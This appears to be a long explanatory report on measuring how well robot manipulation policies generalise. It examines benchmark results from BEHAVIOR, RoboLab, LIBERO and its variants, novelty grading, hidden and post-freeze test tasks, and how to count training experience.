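An instance is one starting arrangement of an activity. Teams could test their systems on ten public instances of each activity, and the organisers then ran the top few systems on 20 hidden ones. The table compares success rates on the public and hidden instances. The 2025 figures come from Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

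| System | Year | Public instances | Hidden instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025 | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Comet | 2025 | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 2025 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| The North Star | 2025 | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| IF1001 | 2026 | 40.9% | 41.2% |
| A²-MEAS | 2026 | 45.4% | 32.0% |

On public instances, the eventual 2025 winner had only the fourth-best success rate, although Comet's public evaluation was incomplete. IF1001's own figure was almost the same in the competition. A²-MEAS had the largest drop from its public result, which *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports. The team may have submitted a different version to the competition, so the drop does not prove that it had fitted its system to the public instances.

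Teams can also raise their scores on public instances more simply, by repeating each one and keeping the best attempt. When He and colleagues did this openly, taking the best result for each instance across all their earlier evaluations, their success rate rose from 40.9% to 79.5%. Repetition has this effect because a robot with a 40% chance of success on each attempt has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The rules in Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Updates* (2026) forbid picking the best attempt and require a single trial per instance. The organisers also hid the scores during the last week so that teams could not use the leaderboard to tune their entries.

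The hidden instances all come from known activities, so Larchenko and colleagues could replace the written instruction with a learned code for each of the 100 activities. As a result, their policy cannot be asked to do any other activity. The winning score is therefore evidence about 100 practised chores in new arrangements. It could support a claim about the other 900 activities on the list only if the 100 were a fair sample, and the challenge page gives no selection method.

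### RoboLab: real-world training, simulated testing

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) objects to tests, including BEHAVIOR-1K, in which policies train and compete in the same simulator. A policy can learn the simulator's quirks and score well without getting better in the real world. In the paper's own experiments, all the policies had learned to control the robot from recordings of physical DROID arms, and the simulator was used only for testing.

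RoboLab-120 has 120 tasks in which a simulated DROID arm moves objects around a table. The scenes, instructions and camera positions are fixed. Software checks where the objects end up and awards partial credit for steps such as grasping an object and holding it over the right container. Each policy got ten trials per task, or 1,200 in all.

In early results, the best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had a success rate of only 28.0% and a progress score of 43%. With vaguer instructions for the same tasks, its success rate fell to 15.3%.

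By early December 2026, NVIDIA, which runs the leaderboard, listed a system called AMP1 in first place with 86.0% over 3,000 trials. The next two systems scored 57.1% and 51.0%. NVIDIA classes AMP1 as a language-model agent. The company has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

AMP1's score on these tasks comes from 3,000 trials, so chance could shift it by little more than a percentage point either way. It is much less certain how well the score generalizes to other tasks, because the researchers picked these by hand and all of them involve rigid objects on a table. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that cloth, cables and work requiring careful control of force are missing or underrepresented.

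RoboLab's difficulty labels are also somewhat suspect. RoboLab calculates difficulty from the number of steps in a task plus a bonus for the hardest skill involved. Yet π0.5 did slightly better on "moderate" tasks (31.5%) than on "simple" ones (29.7%), and so did AMP1 (87.7% against 86.8%). Generality depends on failures at easy tasks, so measuring it would require a better scale.

### Validating a simulation

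Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab's results with RoboArena's to find out whether RoboLab predicts physical performance. Four policies had results on both tests and ranked in the same order on each, with π0.5 first. The Spearman correlation, which considers only order, was therefore 1.00. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.68.

This evidence is useful but limited. Two random orderings of four policies would match exactly by chance one time in 24. The policies were also far apart, with RoboLab success rates of 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%, and a test that can separate them may not be able to separate policies with closer scores. Four policies are too few to support NVIDIA's claim, on its leaderboard, that policies rank in RoboLab "as they do in the real world".

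Agreement on rank would not establish absolute success rates, even with a hundred policies. If the same four policies succeeded 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time on physical robots, the Spearman correlation would still be 1.00 because the order would be the same. RoboArena's ratings cannot show which success rates are right, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 200 points to every policy's rating would change none of the predictions.

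The four policies in the comparison were also all trained on the same DROID recordings, and none was a language-model agent. AMP1 is such an agent, and it also uses depth measurements, which may be cleaner in a simulator than from a real camera. RoboLab's ranking could therefore be accurate for the original four and still overstate AMP1's real-world performance.

A more direct method is to compare success rates in both settings. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that the company adjusted until the simulated arms matched the physical arms' movements to within millimetres when given the same commands. For a model trained only on real data, simulated and physical scores had a linear correlation of 0.84. That is stronger evidence than a shared ranking of four policies, but it doesn't show that the success rates match, since a simulator that always halved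 the true rate would have a correlation of 1.

An evaluator who wants to use simulated success rates to estimate physical ones has to compare the two on a random sample of the simulated tasks. The evaluator builds physical copies of those tasks and runs the same policy on both versions, with the same time limit and definition of success. If the rates differ by 20 percentage points on the sample, they may well differ by as much on the remaining tasks. The evaluator also needs to repeat the check for each new kind of system.

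### Who chooses the tasks

Developers have the most freedom to choose tasks that suit their robots. *Understanding Robots* notes that robot companies often tune a machine for one job, so a good result is weak evidence that it can do even closely related jobs. In an extreme example, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for the 100 metres, but the robots in that race ran into a barrier at the end instead of stopping, and one caught fire.

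For many leading American systems, nearly all the available evidence comes from demonstrations chosen by the developer. The same article reports almost no independent testing of the top American models, and most of the American entries on public leaderboards are open models from organisations such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI.

Having outsiders choose the tasks removes the developer's influence, but outsiders have their own biases. Benjie Holson picked his household challenges because he expected robots to find them hard. RoboArena's evaluators are mostly robotics researchers, who probably set tasks that a single arm with a gripper might be able to do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. An independent company's choice of tasks is fairer than a developer's,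 but sampling only ten can still produce an error of 15 points.

Surveys of need have the advantage of defining a population of tasks. If people say which chores they want done, a robot's score on a random sample of those chores estimates how much of the wanted work it could do. However, that score is closer to a measure of usefulness than of adaptability. People may mostly want help with dull, repetitive chores, and developers can collect demonstrations of those most easily. The simulator narrows the population further by excluding chores it cannot represent.

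To test the claim about kitchen work, an evaluator could combine the two better methods by taking the kitchen chores from a survey-based list, grouping them by the kind of movement they need, and drawing four at random from each of five groups. Before the draw, the evaluator should remove any chores that are physically impossible for the robot, perhaps because it cannot reach the top shelf, and publish what was removed. If half the list was removed, the results would support a much narrower claim about kitchen work.

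## Making the test tasks new to the robot

A random draw from a list of kitchen chores gives a fair sample, but the chores may not be new to the robot. The evaluator also needs to know how much, and in what way, each task differs from the robot's training.

### Grades of novelty

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to put a particular cup on a particular shelf. An evaluator could change the task in any of the ways below, listed roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

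| What is new | Example | Does the correct movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting or position | Someone dims the lamp, or the cup starts 20 cm to the left | Not for the lamp, but yes for the cup |
| Object of a known kind | A taller mug with a thicker handle | Slightly |
| Place | A stranger's kitchen with a higher shelf | Yes |
| Instruction | "Put away what I drink from", or "put the cup in the sink" | Only if the goal differs |
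| Combination of known skills | Open a cupboard, which the robot learned separately, then put the cup inside | Each part is familiar, but the sequence is not |
| Skill | Unscrew a jar, when no demonstration included twisting | Almost entirely |
| Physical rules, in the middle of the task | The shelf starts to tilt once the cup is on it | Yes, and without warning |

The last column follows an idea in Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. Their scheme, STAR-Gen, starts from a base task, which consists of a range of starting scenes, an instruction and a rule for success. Each change to the base task, or perturbation, gets one or more of three labels:

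- **Visual:** the first camera images differ.
- **Semantic:** the instruction differs.
- **Behavioural:** an expert would have to move differently.

Repainting the shelf is a purely visual change, while moving the cup is both visual and behavioural. The labels combine in seven ways. Gao and colleagues divide these further into 22 kinds of change, from lighting to the hidden weight of an object.

They tried the scheme on a physical arm with three vision-language-action models. For each of four base tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, they recorded 10 or 50 demonstrations in the test scene and fine-tuned the policies on them. They then ran the base tasks and 55 altered versions five times per policy, for a total of 885 trials. The policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required new movements, although moving the camera was an exception.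 They also mostly performed poorly when instructions were reworded, even though each contained a language model.

A policy that handled one kind of visual change well tended to handle the others well, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average correlation between categories of change was 0.02. These figures are rough and come from a handful of policies, but they suggest that success with a repainted sink barely predicts how a robot will perform when the carrot moves. An evaluator therefore needs to test each category separately.

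A success rate also mixes different ways of dealing with novelty. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) separates three problems: tolerating novel disturbances, detecting that something is novel, and adapting to it. A robot that shelves the cup under a flickering lamp has tolerated the novelty. If the shelf starts to tilt, the robot has to detect the problem and then adapt, perhaps by moving the cup to the counter. An evaluator can test detection separately by including trials in which the robot should stop, for example because there is no cup.

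### LIBERO and memorised layouts

LIBERO is a widely used collection of 130 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Developers usually report results on 40 of the tasks, and the best policies succeed in nearly all trials. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes one with a success rate of 99.0%.

The test tasks, however, are the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals are identical, and that the starting positions differ by too little for a person to notice. A policy can therefore score well by replaying a memorised movement. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, a policy picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the policy reached for the empty space. It also fetched the dressing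 when the instruction was "xxx". In another test, a policy could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

LIBERO-PRO is a benchmark built from such changes. It restyles the objects, moves them, rewords the instruction, assigns a different task in the same scene, or changes the surroundings. Researchers have since tested several policies on it. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) describes PatchWAM, which was trained on the original LIBERO data. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) presents a small policy of the same name. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight reasoning model to control an arm. The table gives success rates averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. A dash means that the paper's main results give no separate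 figure.

| Policy | Original tasks | Objects restyled | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | New task, same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92% | 91% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 96% | 21% | 96% | 1% |
| PatchWAM | 98% | 81% | 9% | 97% | 5% |
| RageVLA | 96% | 72% | 59% | 93% | 52% |
| Tang and colleagues' model | 74% | – | 58% | – | 57% |

The first three policies did well when the movement they had learned was still correct and mostly failed when it was not. An overall average hides this. OpenVLA, an older policy, scores 52% overall on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard even though it never succeeded with moved objects or new tasks.

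Singh and Kanjilal also measured how far an object has to move before π0.5 fails. On ten tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, it succeeded every time with the object in its usual place. Its success rate fell to about 91% when the object was moved 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm, and roughly 10% or less at 28 cm. At 35 cm it never succeeded, but half of those trials were impossible for any robot because the benchmark's files placed the object out of reach or the basket off the table. Evaluators who alter a task should check that it can still be done, for instance by having a person teleoperate the robot to complete it.

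A software error may also have lowered some of the new-task scores, making robots look unable to follow instructions. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the goal changes, so a policy may receive the old instruction while the software checks for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard scores this affects. They cite an independent re-run in which π0.5's success rate on new tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction. The gap between π0.5 and Tang and colleagues' model would then be about 31 percentage points instead of 57, which is still large.

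#### Different perturbations, different verdicts

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the same benchmark in seven other ways. The table gives its results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera moved | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction rewritten | 61.0% | 81.5% |
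| Lighting changed | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background changed | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise added | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Moving the camera was among the most damaging changes, even though it leaves the task the same. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which is debatable here because the camera could move to twice its original distance or swing far around the scene. A camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of trials after the main camera moved.

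OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of rewritten instructions did not come from good language skills. On one of the four groups of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction as before, so it was evidently not using the words there. When the researchers changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the scene, success fell almost to zero. This result supports LIBERO-PRO's finding about new tasks without relying on its faulty file names.

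In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the policy π0.5 loses 11 points on LIBERO-Plus, which mainly changes what the robot sees, and 44 points on LIBERO-PRO. A developer could choose either figure to describe π0.5's robustness. Testing one change at a time can also overestimate robustness, because Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced performance more than their separate effects predicted.

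Once a benchmark is public, developers can train for its perturbations. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 altered demonstrations and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The model's success rate when the camera was moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) has since scored higher, at 87.8%, after learning only from the official LIBERO demonstrations.

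Scores with moved objects and new tasks have improved less. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reaches 18% with moved objects and 21% on new tasks. The paper treats LIBERO-PRO only as a test of robustness, because the benchmark reuses LIBERO's families of tasks, and does not present the result as evidence that the policy can cope with new environments.

#### Why two later models hold up

RageVLA and the model by Tang and colleagues both succeed in more than half of their trials when objects move or the task changes, but they were trained very differently.

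Singh and Kanjilal used a program to generate about 133,000 simulated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects and fixtures in new places. RageVLA does use what it sees, since its success rate on the grocery tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when the researchers gave its movement controller false object positions but left the camera images correct. But moved objects were routine for RageVLA and unfamiliar to π0.5. A test can therefore differ much more from one robot's training than from another's, in which case ranking the two does not show which adapts better. Singh and Kanjilal make no claim of generality beyond LIBERO.

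Tang and colleagues' model practised LIBERO tasks in simulation by trial and error, without demonstrations, and received a reward only for complete success. Before each movement, it reasons in text about the camera images and then chooses the gripper's next position. When the researchers reduced this reasoning, the model's success rate on the original tasks fell from 74% to 22%. Much of its ability therefore comes from working out each move.

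There is better evidence of transfer for this model. It completed 39.0% of trials on LIBERO's longer tasks without having practised any of them, up from 0.4% before training. It also did well in simulators and on robots that it had not trained with. Memorised layouts are therefore unlikely to explain its success. The model is slower than a conventional policy, needing about four seconds to reason before each movement even on very fast hardware.

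### New homes, new tasks and new robots

LIBERO's variants all run in one simulator. Testing in unfamiliar buildings is a larger step. Physical Intelligence acknowledged in 2025 that developers had tested its π0 and similar policies in places that closely matched their training. The company tested the successor, π0.5, in three kitchens and three bedrooms in real homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (2025) describes giving the robot broad commands, such as to put the dishes in the sink, and leaving it to work out the steps. The robot also had to put items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. The paper reports that the robot consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home.

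Testing π0.5 in these six rooms was an advance over testing it in the training laboratory. The rooms, layouts and objects were new, but tidying up is an ordinary household task. The test is good evidence that π0.5 can work in a new place, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a new kind of work. Six rooms are also a small sample of the world's homes.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model performed tasks that were never in the training data, including using unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and attributes this to recombining known skills. It also reports that a new robot folded laundry although the company had no folding data for that robot. This is impressive, but if the training data included other robots folding laundry, the model was applying a skill it already had to a new body.

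Tang and colleagues' physical trials tested a new robot on both practised and new tasks. Their final model had practised two tasks in simulation, picking up an object and aligning three blocks with a set square. It completed 18 of 30 trials of those tasks on a two-armed robot it had never controlled, while the untrained model completed none. An earlier version had practised only on LIBERO, so both the tasks and the robot were new to it, and it completed seven. Reporting only the final model's result would leave unclear how much of its success depended on practising the same tasks.

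#### Sixty tasks proposed by a language model

In November 2026 the Chinese startup LiberAI tested its Liber-0 model on 60 tasks that GPT-6 had generated at random. The company had collected no robot demonstrations specifically for these tasks, and it ran ten physical trials of each. 智东西's *清华00后博士，发世界模型，真机成绩远超GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the success rates for Liber-0 and for GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by itself in three trials of each task.

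| Group of 20 tasks | Liber-0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 63.5% | 8.3% |
| Short tasks of other kinds | 34.0% | 5.0% |
| Complex tasks with several steps | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| All 60 tasks | 36.0% | 5.0% |

The scores for each group are more informative than the total, which depends on the mix of tasks and has a standard error of up to six percentage points. The decline from 63.5% to 10.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the complex tasks differ in both length and kind of movement, so it is unclear which caused the decline.

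The comparison with Astra is less useful. Astra succeeded in nine of 180 trials (5%) and took an average of 87 seconds for each decision. Other agents built on Astra have beaten the best earlier policies on two simulated benchmarks, as Tang and colleagues note, so the result may depend heavily on LiberAI's harness.

Having a language model propose the tasks prevents the developer from simply choosing the ones its robot does best, but it doesn't make the tasks new to the robot. A language model trained on many descriptions of household life will probably suggest common activities, which are also the most likely to appear in training videos. Liber-0 was trained on over 2.2 million hours of human experience data. *LiberAI发布世界动作模型Liber‑0* (杨, 2026) lists the sources of this data, which include internet videos, first-person recordings, sensor gloves and other robots. LiberAI's "zero-shot" therefore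 means only that the company made no demonstrations for the test, and the training data may still include people doing the same tasks.

### Changing the physics

People often discover halfway through a job that something behaves unexpectedly, such as a lid that sticks or a full bag that tears. Testing how a robot handles such surprises requires changing how objects respond, because changing their colour or position does not affect the physics.

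*NovPhy* (2023) is a simulated testbed built for this purpose, with five kinds of physical scenario: applying one force, applying several forces, rolling, falling and sliding. The designers add novelties to these scenarios and score each AI agent separately on detecting a novelty and on adapting to it. Human players also attempted the tasks, partly to establish that people could adapt to the novelties, because testers would learn little about the difference between people and machines from a physical change that defeated everybody. NovPhy's agents date from 2023, and controlling a simulation is easier than handling a real slippery cup, so the comparison does not show how current robots would do against people.

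*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot policies under static perturbations, which are present from the start of a trial, and runtime perturbations, which begin while the robot is working. Results were uneven even under static perturbations. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate above 80% under 11 of the 22 static changes and never succeeded under seven others.

For a physical test, an evaluator might use a drawer with a hidden brake. The drawer opens normally in most trials, but in some the brake engages when the drawer is halfway out. The evaluator records whether the robot stops pulling, and whether it then finds the release button. A robot that stops and reports a jam has detected the change but not adapted to it, while one that pulls until the handle breaks has not detected the change.

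### When nobody outside knows the training data

For most leading robots, only the developer knows what the training data contained. Outsiders can sometimes refute a claim that a task is new to the robot by finding a published recording of the task. If they find none, they still cannot confirm the claim, because the developer may have a private recording.

The collections are also too large to inspect by hand. One person watching eight hours a day would need about 750 years to get through Liber-0's 2.2 million hours. Software could search faster, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a match. For example, a robot can learn something about opening jars from a video of a person doing it, though less than from a recording of the same robot doing it.

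STAR-Gen's base tasks avoid part of this problem. The evaluator records demonstrations of a base task, trains the robot on them, and then changes one thing, so the evaluator knows exactly how the altered task differs from those demonstrations. This difference is only an upper limit on the task's novelty, because the developer's other data might include a recording closer to the altered task. For example, a cup moved 20 cm from its place in the demonstrations may be exactly where it stood in an older recording.

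#### Hidden tasks

An evaluator can keep the tasks secret until the test, as Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge does with its starting arrangements. This stops developers from tuning a system to the particular tasks, but they can still prepare it for common tasks, and a secret task may be one of those.

A task may also stay secret for only one test, because many models run on their developers' computers, which receive the instruction and the camera images during every trial. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), for instance, announces a model that controls unfamiliar robots over the internet from $3 an hour. Public access is welcome because anyone with suitable robot arms can test the company's claim that the model can do tasks it was never shown. But after the first trial, the company could, in principle, add the task to its training data.

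#### Tasks made after the model is frozen

If the evaluator invents a task after the developer has stopped changing the model, nobody can have trained the model for that exact task. This is better evidence that the task is new than secrecy alone, which depends on nobody leaking the tasks. The evaluator should hold a copy of the model, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, because a developer can otherwise update a hosted model without notice. The developer also has to stop changing the harness, since adding a ready-made skill for opening jars would help as much as new training data.

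A task written after a robot was trained may still require only familiar skills. "Put the blue mug on the wooden tray" may be a new instruction, but robots have moved many mugs onto many trays. RoboDojo, a benchmark with randomised scenes and unseen instructions, has the same limitation, because an enormous number of arrangements can require the same skills.

#### Purpose-built objects

The strongest of these remedies is to build an object that did not exist during training and that works in an unusual way. An evaluator could make a box whose lid opens only after someone slides a peg sideways and presses a corner, and could choose the direction and the corner at random after the freeze. The training data then cannot include a recording of that box, so the robot has to find out how it works or follow an explanation.

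Pushing and sliding will be familiar to the robot, so even a purpose-built box more often tests a new combination of skills than an entirely new skill. Handling an odd box is also unlike most of what people want robots to do. A robot might fail with the box but cope well in a stranger's kitchen, or be good at puzzles but poor at folding towels. A sensible test would use ordinary chores for most tasks and purpose-built objects for the rest, to check whether success depends on familiar equipment. The evaluator also needs several versions of each object, because once a test is published, developers know what to practise next.

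Disclosure is also useful alongside these methods. A developer can search its own data for the closest matches to the test tasks and let an auditor repeat part of the search. Even an incomplete answer, such as "no robot recordings, but an unknown number of human videos", is more informative than calling the tasks "unseen".

### A novelty record for one task

For each task, the evaluator can write down what changed, how they know, and what the robot may have encountered before. The record below is an invented example for a kitchen robot that has to take a tea bag from a purpose-built box and put it in a cup.

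| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base task | Take a tea bag from an ordinary hinged box and put it in a cup; the evaluator supplied 50 demonstrations |
| Freeze | 1 March; the evaluator holds copies of the model and the harness |
| Task created | 8 March, by the evaluator |
| Lighting and positions | Same lighting and range of positions as in the demonstrations |
| Objects | New box with a sliding peg; cup and tea bag from the base task |
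| Place | Same test kitchen as the base task |
| Instruction | Same as for the base task, with no explanation of the peg |
| Combination | Sliding the peg now comes before lifting the lid |
| Skill | The developer's search found 12 robot demonstrations of sliding bolts and many videos of people using them |
| Physical rules | Constant throughout each trial |
| Feasibility | A person opened the box by teleoperating the same robot |
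| Empty trials | In five extra trials there is no box; the correct response is to stop and report this |
| Grade | New object and new combination of known skills |
| Results | Base task, 18 of 20 trials; new box, 7 of 20; empty trials, 4 of 5 |

The place, lighting and instruction are the same in both versions, so the drop from 18 successes to seven is probably due to the box. The seven successes support the claim that the robot can sometimes work out an unfamiliar latch, but not that it acquired a new skill, because its training included sliding bolts. If the developer had refused to search its data, the evaluator would have had to write "unknown" in the skill entry and base the grade only on the object and the date it was built.

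## Counting the experience that robots and people need

The kitchen robot in the novelty record opened a new tea box in seven of 20 trials, after 50 demonstrations with an ordinary box. The same result would be less impressive if the robot had needed 5,000 demonstrations or had practised on the new box overnight. An evaluator therefore has to count the robot's experience before the test, and people's experience too if the claim compares the robot with them.

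### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how performance changes with experience, for example by plotting the success rate after 0, 10 and 50 demonstrations. For each point, the evaluator trains a fresh copy of the robot's pretrained model on that number of demonstrations and runs a series of trials. The point at zero shows what the robot could do before it received anything specific to the task.

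Evaluators commonly reduce a curve to one number in three ways. They report the experience needed to reach a set success rate, the success rate at a fixed budget, or the area under the curve, which amounts to its average height over a range of budgets. The table applies all three to two invented robots that start at 0%. The quick starter reaches 70% after 10 demonstrations and 75% after 50. The slow starter reaches 30% after 10 and 90% after 50. Both success rates rise evenly between those points and stay level after 50 demonstrations.

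| Summary | Quick starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations needed to reach 60% | 9 | 30 |
| Demonstrations needed to reach 80% | Never reaches it | 43 |
| Success rate after 10 demonstrations | 70% | 30% |
| Success rate after 50 demonstrations | 75% | 90% |
| Average height, 0 to 50 demonstrations | 65% | 51% |
| Average height, 0 to 200 demonstrations | 73% | 80% |

Each robot wins three rows. The quick starter would suit a household that can show a new chore only a few times, and the slow starter a factory that can spend a week recording demonstrations. The area under the curve is the hardest summary to interpret because its ranking of the robots depends on where the evaluator ends the horizontal axis. It is better to publish the whole curve and set in advance the budget or success rate that the claim depends on.

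Measuring a curve takes many trials because every point has its own margin of error. According to an estimate on the project page for the Toyota Research Institute's multitask study, 50 trials generally leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. With that much uncertainty, an evaluator often could not tell whether a robot needed 20 demonstrations or 40 to reach 60%.

### What belongs in the budget

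The table lists the main parts of an experience budget. The examples come from the studies discussed below, except the human correction, which is invented.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Hours of data from each source | 1,150 hours from public robot datasets, 468 from the developer's own robots, 45 from simulation and 32 from handheld grippers |
| Task demonstrations | Their number and total length | 229 demonstrations of setting a breakfast table |
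| Autonomous practice | Attempts and robot-hours, physical and simulated | Eight robots practising for 40 minutes |
| Human corrections | How often people intervened, and for how long | A person takes over when a cup starts to slip |
| Engineering | Software and equipment made for the task, and the working time | A program that detects whether a pin is in its hole |
| Attempts during the test | Retries allowed, and whether the system remembers earlier attempts | Up to eight retries |

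The evaluator should list these items without adding them up. Even a count in a single unit can be misleading. One research group took about a minute to record each demonstration, while a company used demonstrations as short as three seconds, so it helps to report the total length of the demonstrations as well as their number.

Developers also have some freedom in what they call pretraining. A company could record 1,000 hours of towel folding, add them to its pretraining data, and announce that its robot had learned to fold towels from one demonstration. To prevent this, the evaluator should count any recording of the test task, or of something very similar, as task-specific data, no matter when the robot received it.

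Attempts during the test also count as experience, but they are easy to overlook. People remember earlier trials and improve as they go. A conventional policy starts every trial in the same state, but a language-model agent that keeps notes can also improve. Evaluators should therefore report success on the first attempt separately from success on later ones.

### How much task data pretraining saves

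The Toyota study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, measured how much pretraining can replace demonstrations of the test task. The team designed five long physical tasks to differ from its earlier data, including cutting an apple into slices, installing a bicycle rotor and setting a breakfast table. Evaluators matched each starting scene to a reference image so that every policy faced nearly the same conditions.

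On the breakfast-table task, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations, or about 34, did significantly better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. On five simulated kitchen tasks, the pretrained policies needed less than 30% as much task data as the single-task ones to reach similar performance.

The breakfast result compares progress scores, as the published trial data confirm. The single-task policy never finished setting the table in 50 trials, so success rates can't be used to calculate how much training data pretraining saved. The pretrained policy would only have to match zero. The result is still good evidence that pretraining helped, but it doesn't mean that 34 demonstrations were enough to set a table reliably.

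The researchers also varied the amount of pretraining data, using a quarter of the tasks in their own collection, half of them, all of them, or all of them plus public robot data. With 15% of the task demonstrations, each increase in pretraining data improved the progress score on the simulated tasks. With all the demonstrations, adding the public data no longer made a clear difference. Pretraining and task demonstrations can therefore partly substitute for each other, and pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce.

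Pretraining saves experience overall only if the robot learns enough tasks. If each breakfast demonstration took two minutes (an assumed figure), pretraining saved about 6.5 hours of recording. At that rate, the robot would have to learn about 260 similar tasks to save as many hours as the 1,700 in the pretraining data. Toyota recorded only about 545 of those hours itself, so it would make up its own recording time after about 84 tasks.

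### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Engineering can replace demonstrations too. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, built a system called MT3 that stores demonstrations and replays them. It works in four steps:

1. Software finds the target object in the camera image.
2. It looks up stored demonstrations of the requested skill and picks the one whose object has the most similar shape and position.
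3. It works out how the new object is turned compared with the old one, and moves the gripper to the matching starting point.
4. It replays the recorded motion.

In controlled tests, the researchers compared MT3 with three variants and a conventional behaviour-cloning policy, using between one and 50 demonstrations per task. MT3 did better with three demonstrations than any of the others with 50. The conventional policy improved fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations, while the methods with built-in structure levelled off. The researchers expect the conventional policy to overtake them eventually, but it had not done so by 50 demonstrations. Each result comes from 36 trials on practised tasks or 24 on new objects, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance.

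MT3 was then given one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, which took 17 hours to record. In two trials per task, with other objects lying around and the target turned by up to 45 degrees, MT3 succeeded 78.25% of the time. On 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstrations for, it succeeded 68% of the time. Several earlier systems had needed an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

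This is a large reduction in demonstrations, but the tasks were narrow. Each involved a single interaction, such as unzipping a particular handbag, and unzipping another handbag counted as a separate task. The 1,000 tasks covered 534 distinct motions, which belonged to 31 broad skills such as opening and folding. The 100 extra tasks used the same broad skills, so the 68% is evidence of transfer to new objects, but not of learning a new kind of skill.

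MT3's designers also supplied much of what a conventional policy has to learn, including how to line up the gripper with an object that has moved. But the same software served all 1,000 tasks, so the engineering effort per task may have been small. With this design, the robot cannot correct a motion once the replay begins, and it struggled with plugs, which need millimetre precision, and with fabric, which has to be adjusted as it moves.

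The conventional policy performed about as well after learning 50 tasks from 150 demonstrations in total as it did after learning 12 tasks from 600. Variety can make up for a smaller number of demonstrations, so the budget should record how varied the demonstrations were.

### From an hour of data to a few seconds

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced that its GEN-1 model had matched its predecessor, GEN-0, in some tests with a tenth of the task-specific data and training steps. The company did not identify those tests. The announcement gives success rates for three other comparisons, in which GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data per task.

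| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is strong evidence that pretraining helps. The gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 could have several causes, because Generalist also added reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), human guidance and new techniques for running the model. It is unclear whether the hour of robot data includes all the practice.

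GEN-1's pretraining data had also grown, to more than half a million hours. People recorded the data while wearing low-cost devices, and none came from robots. A person awake for 16 hours a day would need about 86 years to live through that many hours. The tenfold reduction in task data therefore helps a customer who has to record it, but it does not show that GEN-1 needed less experience in total.

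The company's next model needed even less task data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of wallets, after a single demonstration of three to 12 seconds. The model holds the demonstration in its 30-second memory and needs no further training. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) raised the average to 83%.

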